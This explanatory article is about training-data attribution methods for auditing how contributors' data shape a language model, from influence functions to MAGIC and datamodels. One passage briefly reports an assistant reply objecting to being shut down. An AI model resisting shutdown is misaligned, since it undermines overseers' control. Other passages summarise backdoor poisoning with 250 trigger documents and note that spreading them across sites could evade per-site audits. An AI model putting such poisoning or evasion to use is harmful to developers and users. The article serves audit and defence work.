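# Auditing contributors' realized influence on a model with training-data attribution

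## What it means to audit a contributor's influence

Training-data attribution is a family of methods for estimating how a machine-learning model's behavior depends on its training data. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu et al., 2025) lists data selection, fact tracing, defense against attacks and data pricing among the uses of these methods. Auditing contributors is a narrower use. The audit estimates, after training, how much each person, organization, website or model that supplied data shaped the resulting model. A newspaper might want to know whether its archive influenced a chatbot's answers about local politics. A developer might want to know whether a few dozen bad documents caused a behavior that nobody intended.

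### How a model learns from data

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn input text into a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). During training, an algorithm shows the model examples and adjusts the weights when the model gets them wrong (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). A training example can be a web page, a question with a good answer, or a labeled picture.

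The loss measures how badly the model does on an example. For language models it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually came next, as in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026). If the model gave the right next word a 50% chance, its loss on that word is 0.69; at a 5% chance, the loss is 3.0.

The gradient gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. A training step moves all the weights a little in the opposite direction. Suppose a toy model has a single weight and predicts its input times that weight. It trains on one example with input 2 and correct output 6. If the weight starts at 1, the model predicts 2, and with squared error as the loss, the loss is 16 and the gradient is -16. A step of 0.05 times the gradient moves the weight up to 1.8. The prediction becomes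 3.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. Real training repeats this for billions of weights, with a small batch of examples at each step, and each step starts from the weights that the earlier steps produced. No single example determines any of the final weights, so an auditor cannot work out each contributor's influence by inspecting the finished model.

Developers train language models in stages. They first pretrain a model on an immense body of text, much of it from the web, which gives it general knowledge and fluency. They then fine-tune it on a smaller, chosen collection, such as hand-written answers to users' requests. Many developers then add preference data, which consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt with the better one marked. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which has the same title as the survey by Liu and his co-authors, explains that developers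 use comparisons because nobody can write down a loss that captures what people want from a reply. Liu, Shi and Sun take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. Asked who the South African president is, one model replied "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second reply. Developers can use thousands of such marks to train a reward model, which scores replies, and then train the language model to write replies that score well.

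### Who counts as a contributor

A contributor is anyone or anything that supplied an identifiable part of the training data. Contributors include authors, the websites that host their work, companies that sell datasets, and workers who write or label examples. They also include models, because in distillation a "student" model trains on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from such teachers.

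One item can have several contributors. The pair about the South African president involved the person who typed the question, two models (and the companies that made them) and the annotator who chose. A forum post has an author and a host, and perhaps a vendor who cleaned and resold it. An auditor has to decide which of these to credit before calculating influence, because the calculation can't settle that choice. Most attribution research avoids the choice by scoring single examples, though Deng and colleagues also find work on units as small as tokens and as large as whole domains of text. Moving from example scores to contributor scores introduces group effects, since several examples together can have more or less influence than the sum of their individual influences.

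### The removal effect

The basic quantity in such an audit is the removal effect. Suppose the developer had trained the model without a contributor's data and changed nothing else. How different would the behavior be? As a formula:

removal effect = B(model trained without the data) − B(model trained with all the data)

Here B is the behavior measure, a number that quantifies the behavior under audit. If B is the loss on correct answers to a set of chemistry questions, a removal effect of +0.30 means the loss would have been 0.30 higher without the contributor's data, so the data helped. If B is the rate of harmful replies, a positive effect means the data lowered that rate.

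The order of subtraction varies between papers. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, subtract in the order above. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, subtract the model without the data from the model with it, which flips every sign.

Changing only the data between two training runs is hard. Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues stress that a second run on identical data can produce a different model. A single comparison between two runs therefore mixes the effect of the data with chance. To separate them, *LoRIF*, a 2026 paper on attribution at scale, measured how removing each of 50 examples from the training data affected GPT2-small, a tiny language model by current standards. For each of 50 random seeds, the researchers trained one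 model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked one of the examples, all with the same starting weights and data order. This took 2,550 training runs.

Nobody will retrain a frontier model to measure a removal effect, so most methods estimate the effect without retraining. Influence functions, for instance, use gradients and the curvature of the loss. The estimate for an example is called its influence score, and it can differ from the effect that retraining would have measured.

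Averaging over seeds also slightly changes what is measured. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), which introduces a new attribution method, distinguishes the effect of data on "this specific model" from its average effect on newly trained models, and measures the first by fixing every random choice in training. A contributor's realized influence is its effect on the model that the developer actually trained, so the single-model effect seems like the right one to audit. But part of that effect may come from where an example happened to fall in the shuffled training order, so a developer who based payments on it might pay some contributors more by chance.

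The average effect of removing a training point can also miss changes in how much predictions vary between runs. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a point whose removal moved the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary far more from run to run. An audit of average effects would have ranked it below another point.

### Three choices that fix the question

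Li and colleagues argue that "influence" has no definite meaning until an auditor has chosen a behavior measure, a change to the data, and a counterfactual training process, which turns the changed data into a changed model. The auditor might change the data by removing an example or by giving it more or less weight. The training process could be full retraining or a single extra step from the finished weights. These choices define what is being measured, so two methods can give different results for the same example and each be correct for what it measures.

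To show this without the noise of large models, they used FashionMNIST, a standard set of small clothing pictures, and a classifier simple enough to have exactly one best set of weights, so they could calculate the counterfactual quantities to high precision. Each run used 20,000 training examples. For each of 1,000 queries (the test pictures whose classification they wanted to explain), they ranked 1,000 candidate training examples by influence, then changed one of the three choices and ranked them again. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orders match, 0 when they are unrelated and -1 when one reverses the other.

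| What changed | Comparison | Kendall's tau | Overlap of the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior measure | loss vs. soft margin | 1.000 | 100% |
| Behavior measure | loss vs. hard margin | 0.747 | 93% |
| Behavior measure | loss vs. logit | 0.408 | 79% |
| Change to the data | removal vs. very slight extra weight | 0.980 | 94% |
| Change to the data | removal vs. 10,000 times that extra weight | 0.771 | 59% |
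| Training process | one step vs. five steps | 0.957 | 91% |
| Training process | one step vs. full re-optimization | 0.043 | 38% |

The logit is the raw score that the classifier gives to one class, and the hard margin is that score minus the best score among the other classes. Loss and logit put only about 70% of pairs of training examples in the same order (a tau of 0.408), even though all of these measures seem like reasonable ways to express how strongly the model favors the right answer. The soft margin matches the loss perfectly because each is a monotonic function of the other, so switching between them can't change the ranking.

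The last row is the most striking because the two rankings are barely related. It is also the least clean comparison, because the re-optimization figure describes the response to an infinitesimal change in weight and its calculation includes a small stabilizing term. The two sides therefore differ in slightly more than the training process. The pattern was much the same for a small neural network on CIFAR-10, a set of color photographs, where the agreement between removal and extra weight also dropped to about zero.

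*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes attribution as estimating how a model's output would change if an example were "removed or reweighted", and many papers also group the two. Grouping them loses little when the change in weight is slight and the model is simple. In general, though, removal and reweighting can rank contributors differently, so an audit has to choose one.

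An annotator's early choices can change the replies that later annotators see, because preference data requires comparisons of replies from the model in training. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this requirement as one of the main difficulties with preference data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) deals with training in which the model's own behavior affects what data comes next. An auditor who removes the early choices must decide whether to keep the later data as it was or change it to what it would have been without them. Keeping it fixed is much easier, but leaves out any influence the annotator had through the later data.

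### Why the amount of data is a poor guide

Counting how much data each contributor supplied is far simpler than measuring its influence, and current European disclosure rules do roughly that. In July 2025 the European Commission published its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) for the summaries that providers of general-purpose models must make public. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, providers must list the websites from which they took the most data. This list is useful to a rightsholder who wants to know whether a developer used their work, but it ranks sources by volume, which can be a very misleading measure of their effect on the model.

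The clearest evidence comes from deliberate sabotage. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) pretrained 72 language models, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned examples, meaning examples inserted to install a chosen behavior. Each was a snippet of ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. With 250 poisoned examples, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it, but with 100 the attack failed. The larger models saw over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. For the largest model, the 250 examples made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

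These were narrow behaviors, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether they survive the later training that turns a raw model into a public assistant. Even without that test, the result is a good reason not to judge influence by counting documents. It also shows that an audit's findings depend heavily on which behavior it measures. Those 250 documents would appear to have almost no influence if the audit measured ordinary writing quality, but an enormous influence if it measured text after the trigger.

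For some behaviors, the share does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction of the pretraining data and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The damage roughly followed a power law, C times the corrupted fraction raised to an exponent. The share alone still isn't enough to predict the damage, because both C and the exponent changed with model size and training length.

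One experiment suggests that a block of data may have no fixed influence. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026), a model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A second model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 similar lists, written without the instruction and for other users or no named user, the second model answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael. Extra training on the 5,000 lists alone did not produce the effect. The likely explanation is that the model learns by comparison with the clean lists that the name sets the odd examples apart.

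If an auditor removes the 5,000 lists, the German answers should disappear, and they also disappear if the auditor removes the 100,000 clean lists instead. Each block therefore has a removal effect of about -72 percentage points, even though the behavior only reached 72% before any removal.

### Three contributors

The arithmetic can go wrong in an ordinary audit. In this invented example, three contributors supplied all of a model's fine-tuning data, and the behavior measure is the loss on correct answers to a set of medical questions. A positive removal effect means that the loss rises without a contributor's data, so that contributor helped.

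| Contributor | Share of data | Removal effect | Effect per percentage point of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a small clinic | 1% | +0.30 | +0.300 |
| B, a data vendor | 49% | +0.05 | about +0.001 |
| C, a web forum | 50% | -0.05 | -0.001 |

Per percentage point of data, the clinic's contribution helped the model almost 300 times as much as the vendor's. The forum's data slightly harmed the model, which would have had a lower loss without it. Paying contributors by volume would give the clinic 1% of the money and the forum half.

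Raw effects, reported with their signs and the behavior measure, are less convenient than shares of the total but also less misleading. The effects here sum to +0.30, so the clinic's share would be 100%, the vendor's 17% and the forum's -17%, which make little sense as portions. Shares are also unstable. If the forum's effect had been -0.34, the sum would have been 0.01 and the clinic's share 3,000%, though nothing about the clinic had changed. Dropping the minus signs gives a neater split of 75%, 12.5% and 12.5%, but it gives the forum credit for doing harm.

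### Two questions for an audit

The clinic's case is about how much one named contributor mattered, which is what contributors themselves tend to ask. The auditor knows whose data to remove and, with enough resources for the training runs, can measure that contributor's influence by retraining the model without the data.

A developer worried about sabotage instead wants to know whether any small group of examples had far too much influence. Nobody has named a suspect, and there are too many possible groups to check them all. From just 1,000 examples, one can pick about 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) describes the usual workaround, which is to score every example separately and take the top few. This takes little compute but ignores how examples interact.

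Answering one question may not help much with the other. The clinic's +0.30 might come from its whole archive or from ten pages, and the removal effect of the archive would be the same. An attacker could post 250 poisoned documents on 250 different websites. Removing any one site would leave 249 documents in place, probably enough for the attack to work, so an auditor who tested the sites one at a time could find none of them responsible.

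## Estimating influence from one trained model

Most attribution methods estimate how a trained model would have differed if some of its training data had been removed. The oldest of these methods is the influence function, which the statisticians Frank Hampel and R. Dennis Cook developed in the 1970s to measure how much a single data point can change a statistical estimate. Early applications were tiny, and one from 1980 had 24 data points and a model with 10 parameters. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the method to modern machine learning.

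### Deriving the formula

Suppose that training finds the weights θ* with the lowest possible average loss over n examples, and an auditor wants to know what removing one example, z, would do. The derivation begins with a much gentler change. It gives z a little extra weight, ε, so that training now minimizes

R(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

Here R is the average loss over all n examples, and L(z, θ) is the loss on z. Since z has a weight of 1/n in the average, setting ε to −1/n removes z.

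At a minimum the gradient is zero, because otherwise a small step would lower the loss further. The new weights θ_ε must therefore satisfy

∇R(θ_ε) + ε ∇L(z, θ_ε) = 0

Call the shift in the weights Δ. When ε is tiny, so is Δ, and the gradient of R at the new weights is roughly HΔ. The matrix H, called the Hessian, holds the second derivatives of R. It describes the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. (The gradient of R at the old weights would also appear here, but it is zero.) Dropping every term much smaller than ε leaves

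HΔ + ε ∇L(z, θ*) ≈ 0, so Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

With ε = −1/n, the weights shift by (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*). The last step turns this shift into a change in behavior by taking its product with the query gradient ∇B, the gradient of the behavior measure:

estimated removal effect = (1/n) ∇B(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

Training on z moves the weights against the gradient of its loss, so removing z moves them back along that gradient. The inverse Hessian determines how far they move in each direction. Koh and Liang describe it as the "resistance" of the other training points. Where many examples constrain the weights, the curvature is high and removing one example changes little. An unusual example can have far more influence because few others constrain the weights in the same direction.

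### Nine zeros and a ten

A model can be as simple as a single number fitted to the data. If the data are nine 0s and one 10, and the loss is half the squared error, the best number is the mean, 1, and the curvature is 1 everywhere. At the mean, the gradient of the loss on the 10 is 1 − 10 = −9. The formula predicts that removing the 10 will change the mean by (1/10) × 1 × (−9) = −0.9. The true change is −1, because the nine remaining values average 0.

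The missing 0.1 comes from a term that the derivation dropped. Removing an example also removes its share of the curvature, lowering the total from 1 to 0.9, and dividing −0.9 by 0.9 gives exactly −1. This error is negligible for one document among billions, but it grows with the share of the data removed. In this model, the formula would estimate only half the true effect of a contributor who supplied half the data.

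Now suppose the behavior measure is half the squared error on a new value, 4. This error is 4.5 when the mean is 1 and 8 when the mean is 0, so the removal effect is +3.5. The query gradient is 1 − 4 = −3, and the formula gives −3 × −0.9 = +2.7. The estimate has the right sign but is too small, partly because the formula treats the loss as a straight line when it curves upward.

### Where the formula works

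The formula works well on models that have a single best set of weights and whose training reaches it. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. They took the 500 training images with the largest influence scores for one test image and retrained the model without each in turn. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the measured ones.

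The researchers also used the scores to look for outsized influence. They trained a classifier on the records of about 20,000 patients to predict who would return to hospital. They removed 20 of the 24 young children from the training data, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted, and the model then misjudged many children in the test set. Inspecting its weights didn't expose the problem, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one that marked a patient as a child. For a misjudged child picked at random, the influence scores of the four training children were 30 to 40 times as large as the next highest. A developer looking for a few bad documents would hope for a result like this, though the model was far simpler than a neural network.

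### What fails in neural networks

Large networks usually have many equally good sets of weights, so retraining can end at a different set for reasons unrelated to z. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, to save computation or to prevent overfitting, so the gradient that the derivation sets to zero isn't zero.

Zero or negative curvature also causes problems. Suppose a network's predictions depend only on the sum of two weights. Raising one and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change the predictions, so the curvature in that direction is zero and inverting the Hessian means dividing by zero. In other directions, the curvature can be negative. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small number, λ, to the curvature in every direction before inverting. Many methods also replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation whose curvature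 is never negative.

In the mean example, setting the damping term λ to 0.5 raises the curvature from 1 to 1.5 and shrinks the predicted change from −0.9 to −0.6. Damping shrinks the change most in directions that the rest of the data barely constrains, where a small and unusual contributor may have had the most effect.

The Hessian's size is a separate problem. For the digit classifier, with 7,840 weights, it has about 61 million entries. For a model with a billion weights, it would have 10¹⁸. Koh and Liang avoided building it by solving for the product of H⁻¹ and the query gradient step by step, using calculations that each take about as much compute as an ordinary gradient. They then multiplied the result by every training gradient. The slow step, solving for the product, is therefore done once per query rather than once per training example.

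*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* reports an encouraging test on a small neural network. Training hadn't converged and the influence calculation needed damping, but the estimates had a correlation of 0.86 with measured changes in loss. However, the network had only 2,616 weights, the test covered only the 100 training images with the largest scores, and the changes were measured by continuing training from the finished weights instead of starting again.

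### What damped estimates approximate

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked out what damped estimates describe when the original assumptions fail. They called it the proximal Bregman response. It starts from the finished weights θ_s, wherever training happened to stop, and finds the weights θ that minimize

(1/n) Σ D(new prediction, old prediction) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ_s‖²

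The sum runs over the training examples. The Bregman divergence D measures how far each prediction has moved from the finished model's prediction. When the loss is half the squared error, D is half the squared distance between the two predictions. The middle term is subtracted, so it favors a higher loss on z. The last term comes from damping and penalizes large changes in the weights.

A damped influence score estimates the effect of making the finished model unlearn one example while keeping its other predictions and its weights close to where they were. The resulting model can be very different from one that never trained on the example.

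Bae and colleagues split the gap between influence estimates and the results of retraining into five parts. Three arise because the estimates are for a different counterfactual from retraining: they start from the finished weights, stay close to them, and use weights that haven't converged. The other two are calculation errors, from the linear approximation and from computing the inverse inexactly. In every neural network they tried, the first three parts accounted for most of the gap. In logistic regression, all five were small.

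They also compared influence estimates with measured changes in test loss, using networks trained on handwritten digits. The table gives rank correlations.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continuing from the finished weights | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | -0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | -0.07 | -0.51 | 0.77 |
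| ResNet-20 | -0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The experiments removed only about 20 random examples per network, and one image rarely matters much, so chance may explain part of the poor agreement with retraining. But chance doesn't easily explain the contrast with the last column.

Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions accurately estimate the proximal Bregman response rather than the effect of retraining, and that this response is good enough for tasks such as finding mislabeled examples. They also point out that retraining can mislead. If an auditor continues training a half-trained model without z, much of the change comes from the extra training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents the proximal Bregman response as a classical way to avoid the unrealistic assumptions of the original influence-function method.

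This defense works well for debugging, where a developer can look at the top-scoring examples and judge them. It is much weaker for contributors, because a publisher who wants to know how the model would have turned out without its archive needs the removal effect. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) expect such estimates to miss events like the formation of complex circuits during training, since the estimates only describe small changes around the finished weights. An archive that helped a model acquire a skill early on could get a low score if the finished model no longer depends on it.

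### Cheaper ways to compare gradients

Most methods built for large networks keep the formula's basic form, with a query gradient on one side and a training gradient on the other. They differ mainly in what they put between the two and how much of each gradient they keep.

Gradient similarity leaves out the curvature and takes the dot product of the two gradients, or the cosine of the angle between them. In Koh and Liang's classifier of 1s and 7s, many of the training images that made a test 7 harder to recognize were themselves 7s, but ignoring the curvature made every training 7 look helpful. An audit based on gradient similarity could likewise credit a website for being on topic when its pages made the model's answers worse.

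TracIn (Pruthi et al., 2020) sums gradient products over several checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. A training step on z moves the weights against the gradient of z's loss, which changes the behavior measure by roughly the learning rate times the product of the two gradients. The sum therefore approximates the total change from all the steps that used z. This captures influence from early in training that the final gradients might miss, but it assumes that later steps leave each change intact.

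TRAK (Park et al., 2023) multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which shrinks it from billions of numbers to perhaps a few thousand. This random projection roughly preserves the dot products between gradients, so the short versions can stand in for the originals. TRAK then treats the network as a linear model with the short gradients as inputs, which makes the curvature matrix small enough to invert. The projection adds noise, and the linear model doesn't account for how training changes the gradients.

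EK-FAC keeps much more of the curvature by using the structure of each layer's gradient. In a typical layer, the gradient for one token is the product of two short lists: the numbers that enter the layer and the gradient at its output. If the two lists vary independently, two small matrices can describe the layer's curvature and can be inverted separately. EK-FAC then measures the curvature again along the main directions of those matrices, which corrects some of the error. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full curvature matrix would have 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, while the two small matrices have 34 million in total. EK-FAC ignores curvature that links different layers.

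This approximation made influence functions practical for language models. Grosse and colleagues used it on models with up to 52 billion weights, when the previous record was 300 million. The approximation's accuracy was similar to that of slower step-by-step solvers, but they measured accuracy against the proximal Bregman response rather than against retraining. They used only the weights in the multilayer perceptron layers, studied pretrained models without fine-tuning, and searched only a fraction of the training text.

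One of their shortcuts was to score only passages that shared distinctive words with the query. This saves much computation but could miss important contributors. When they looked for the sources of a reply in which an assistant objected to being shut down, the top passages for the 52-billion-weight model shared few words with the query. The highest-scoring passage was a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer seems lonely.

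LoGra combines ideas from TRAK and EK-FAC. It projects a layer's input activations and output gradients separately before multiplying them, so it never has to compute the full gradient. If each is reduced to 64 numbers, a layer with 16.8 million weights needs only 4,096 numbers per training example. Information outside the random projection is lost.

TrackStar, which Chang and colleagues designed for searching pretraining data, also projects the gradients. Before projecting, it rescales each gradient entry using the optimizer's running averages of squared gradients. Afterward, it uses a matrix of correlations between gradient entries to correct for directions common to many examples, which keeps generic features of text from dominating the ranking. Finally, it scales every gradient to length 1.

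That last step helps with search, since a strange document with a huge gradient would otherwise appear near the top for every query. But it also removes the gradient's size, which matters for an audit of realized influence. If two documents have gradients in the same direction but one gradient is ten times as large, they get the same score, although the formula would give one of them ten times the effect. TrackStar scores can rank documents by relevance, but they aren't estimates of a change in loss.

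Bayesian influence functions avoid inverting the Hessian, so they work even when it has no inverse. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single set of trained weights with averages over many nearby sets. A training example's score comes from the covariance between its loss and the behavior measure across these sets. If weights that fit the example badly also tend to do badly on the query, the example probably helped. In the mean example, sampling weights from a bell curve around 1 with variance 1/10 gives a covariance of −0.9 between the weight and the loss on the 10, the same as the classical formula. The auditor has to choose how widely to sample, which Kreer and colleagues list as an open problem, along with limits of about 3 billion weights and 50 million tokens.

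### Following the training run

All the methods above except TracIn work from a finished model, so they can't account for when an example appeared in training, which can change its influence. For example, suppose a model with one parameter starts at 0 and trains first on the value 10 and then on the value 0, with half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.5. The parameter moves from 0 to 5 and then back to 2.5. Without the 10 it would have stayed at 0, so the removal effect is −2.5. If the 10 comes last, the parameter ends at 5 and the removal effect is −5.

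TracIn would give −5 in both cases, because it doesn't subtract what the later step undid. Trajectory-based methods account for this by multiplying the initial change by a factor for each later step, which for plain gradient descent is (1 − learning rate × curvature). Here that factor is 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which gives the correct −2.5.

In a large network, each factor is an enormous matrix and there may be hundreds of thousands of steps. SOURCE, which Bae and colleagues introduced in 2024, divides training into a few segments and treats the curvature and gradients as constant within each one. It needs only a handful of checkpoints and doesn't assume that training reached a minimum, but it averages out changes within a segment and doesn't account for exactly where in the segment an example appeared.

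MAGIC avoids that approximation by working backward through every update the optimizer made. Ilyas and Engstrom attach an adjustable weight to each training example's loss, then use the chain rule to calculate how the query loss at the end of training responds to each weight. One backward pass scores every training example, without Hessian inversion or damping. When the researchers removed random 1% subsets of an image classifier's training data, the predicted losses had a correlation of 0.96 with the losses after retraining, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier methods.

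MAGIC is still a first-order estimate. It measures the response to a tiny change in an example's weight and extrapolates linearly to the example's full removal. This works only if training is smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in the weight roughly doubles its effect. Ilyas and Engstrom acknowledge that many standard training recipes are not smooth, though developers can often find a smooth variant. This is awkward for an audit after the fact, because a model trained with the altered recipe is not quite the model that the developer released.

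The backward pass takes about as much compute as training, and each query needs its own pass. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the total compute by exploiting the fact that one pass can handle any weighted combination of queries. An auditor who only cares about the average loss on a thousand medical questions therefore needs one pass, while scoring each question separately would normally take a thousand.

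For that case, Chen and colleagues offer two algorithms that run a limited number of well-chosen combinations and reconstruct the rest. MAGE is designed to recover the scores as accurately as possible, which favors queries with large scores. SPELL gives every query equal importance and is designed to achieve a high linear datamodeling score, which measures how well summed scores predict the results of retraining. The researchers tested both algorithms on a small image classifier and a language model with 92 million weights.

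### Errors in trajectory-based estimates

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined where these methods go wrong. They measured the effect of leaving an example out of one training update and then replaying the rest of the run. They grouped the errors by cause: a formula that doesn't match the real training setup, mathematical approximations, and small numerical differences between runs. The numerical differences mattered relatively little.

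The largest mismatch was the optimizer. Most trajectory methods assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and adjusts the step size for each weight. Removing an example also changes those averages, which affects later steps. Deng and colleagues derived a version called AdamW-influence that accounts for these effects. On GPT-2, at the lowest learning rate they tried, it raised the rank correlation between estimated and measured effects from 0.48 to 0.84.

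Even with the right optimizer, accuracy depended heavily on the learning rate. For Llama 3.2-1B, a small language model, the correlation was 0.67 at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ but 0.28 at 6 × 10⁻⁶. Each training step adds a little error from the linear approximation, and larger steps add more. These errors accumulate until the end of training, so estimates were more reliable for examples from late in training than for early ones.

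An audit of contributors would have to account for the bias this creates. If a developer trained on one vendor's data first and another's last, the early vendor's scores would be less reliable even if both had the same real influence. Deng and colleagues partly address this with a formula that estimates the error for each example without retraining. On small image classifiers, the estimated and true rankings of the errors had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.89. They didn't study MAGIC, which already follows the real optimizer but relies on a similar linear extrapolation.

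### What an auditor needs to run them

Every one of these methods needs the candidate training data as well as the model. Beyond that, their requirements differ widely.

| Method | Further access | Main work | Main storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | none | one gradient per training example | little, if scored immediately |
| TracIn | several checkpoints | one gradient per example per checkpoint | the checkpoints |
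| TRAK, LoGra | none | one projected gradient per example | short gradients, reusable for new queries |
| EK-FAC | none | fitting the curvature, then one gradient per example | two matrices per layer |
| TrackStar | optimizer averages | fitting the correlations, then one gradient per example | short gradients, reusable for new queries |
| Bayesian influence functions | none | losses on every example at many sampled weights | the sampled losses |
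| SOURCE | checkpoints from the whole run | curvature and gradients for each segment | checkpoints and curvature matrices |
| MAGIC | training code, data order, random seeds and optimizer state | a replay of training and one backward pass per query | saved training states |

Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), whose open-source library *Bergson* includes most of these methods, advise auditors to use the one closest to MAGIC that their compute budget allows. Developers of open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen release only the final weights, so auditors cannot use MAGIC or SOURCE for these models' pretraining. They can still use both methods on their own fine-tuning runs.

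Storage can be a serious obstacle for MAGIC. Its original version saves few training states but has to recompute many steps. Quirke and colleagues added a version that avoids most of the recomputation by saving a number of states that grows with the square root of the number of steps. A run of 10,000 steps would require saving on the order of 100 states. For a model with 7 billion weights, each state takes about 84 gigabytes at standard precision, so the total would be over 8 terabytes.

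The auditor can reduce the computing resources this takes by training only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. Quirke and colleagues used an adapter to run MAGIC on a 7-billion-weight model fine-tuned on 130 million tokens, then checked the scores by retraining. Removing the 10% of tokens with the highest scores raised the loss on biosecurity questions by 0.062, about 21 times as much as removing a random 10%.

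In their paper on *dattri-LLM*, a competing library, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured both the accuracy and the speed of attribution methods. They trained three models for 16 updates on 512 short passages, and gave each method one high-end GPU and a terabyte of disk. The table shows the rank correlation between each method's scores and the measured effect of removing single passages, followed by the time needed to score 64 queries.

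| Method | GPT-2 (124 million weights) | Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | OLMo-3 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.83, 21 minutes | did not fit | did not fit |
| AdamW-influence, full gradients | 0.85, 19 minutes | did not fit | did not fit |
| AdamW-influence, sampled gradient entries | 0.76, 28 seconds | 0.64, 103 seconds | 0.63, 170 seconds |
| SOURCE | 0.77, 14 minutes | 0.28, 7.8 hours | did not fit |
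| EK-FAC | 0.66, 17 seconds | 0.43, 7 minutes | 0.40, 57 minutes |
| TrackStar | 0.52, 34 seconds | 0.33, 5 minutes | 0.37, 6 minutes |

Sampling gradient entries offers the best balance here, and it was the only approach to stay above 0.6 at 7 billion weights. But some of dattri-LLM's developers also invented AdamW-influence, and a short run with a low learning rate is close to ideal for a trajectory method. Quirke and colleagues tested some of the same methods on a different GPT-2 fine-tuning run, comparing summed scores with 400 retrained models. MAGIC reached 0.98, SOURCE 0.39 and EK-FAC only 0.26. The two tests measure different things, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a respectable EK-FAC score in one setting may be a poor guide in another.

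Attribution methods that need less compute now run on much larger models. Liu and colleagues used gradient similarity and EK-FAC on a model with 110 billion weights, using four GPUs. Gradient similarity processed 6.9 passages of 512 tokens per second. At that rate, scoring a trillion tokens of pretraining data would take about nine years, or a little over three days on 4,000 GPUs if the work divides evenly. Storing the compressed gradients for later queries would be harder. Each passage requires 4,096 two-byte numbers for each of the model's 560 scored layers, so a trillion tokens would fill about 9 petabytes.

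## Estimating influence by training on many subsets

Gradient-based methods start from a finished model and estimate what retraining would have done. The alternative is to retrain the model many times on different subsets of the data. This takes far more computing power but needs no assumptions about curvature or convergence. Researchers use it both to attribute influence and to check gradient-based estimates.

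### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, turned attribution into an ordinary prediction problem. The aim is to predict how a newly trained model will behave on one query, knowing only which examples were in its training set. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a random subset of the training data, such as half of it.
2. Train a new model on that subset from scratch.
3. Record the behavior measure for the query.
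4. After many repetitions, fit a regression that predicts the behavior from the list of included examples.

The fitted regression is called a datamodel. In its linear form, the predicted behavior for a subset S is

B̂(S) = θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ

where xᵢ is 1 if example i is in S and 0 if it isn't. The weight θᵢ is the example's influence score. Ilyas and colleagues chose the weights that minimize

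(1/m) Σⱼ (B̂(Sⱼ) − B(Sⱼ))² + λ Σᵢ |θᵢ|

over m trained models. The first term is the prediction error. The second penalizes large weights and pushes many of them to exactly zero, on the assumption that a given prediction depends on relatively few examples. This penalty matters a great deal. Without it, a regression on 300,000 models predicted worse than one on 10,000 models with a well-chosen penalty.

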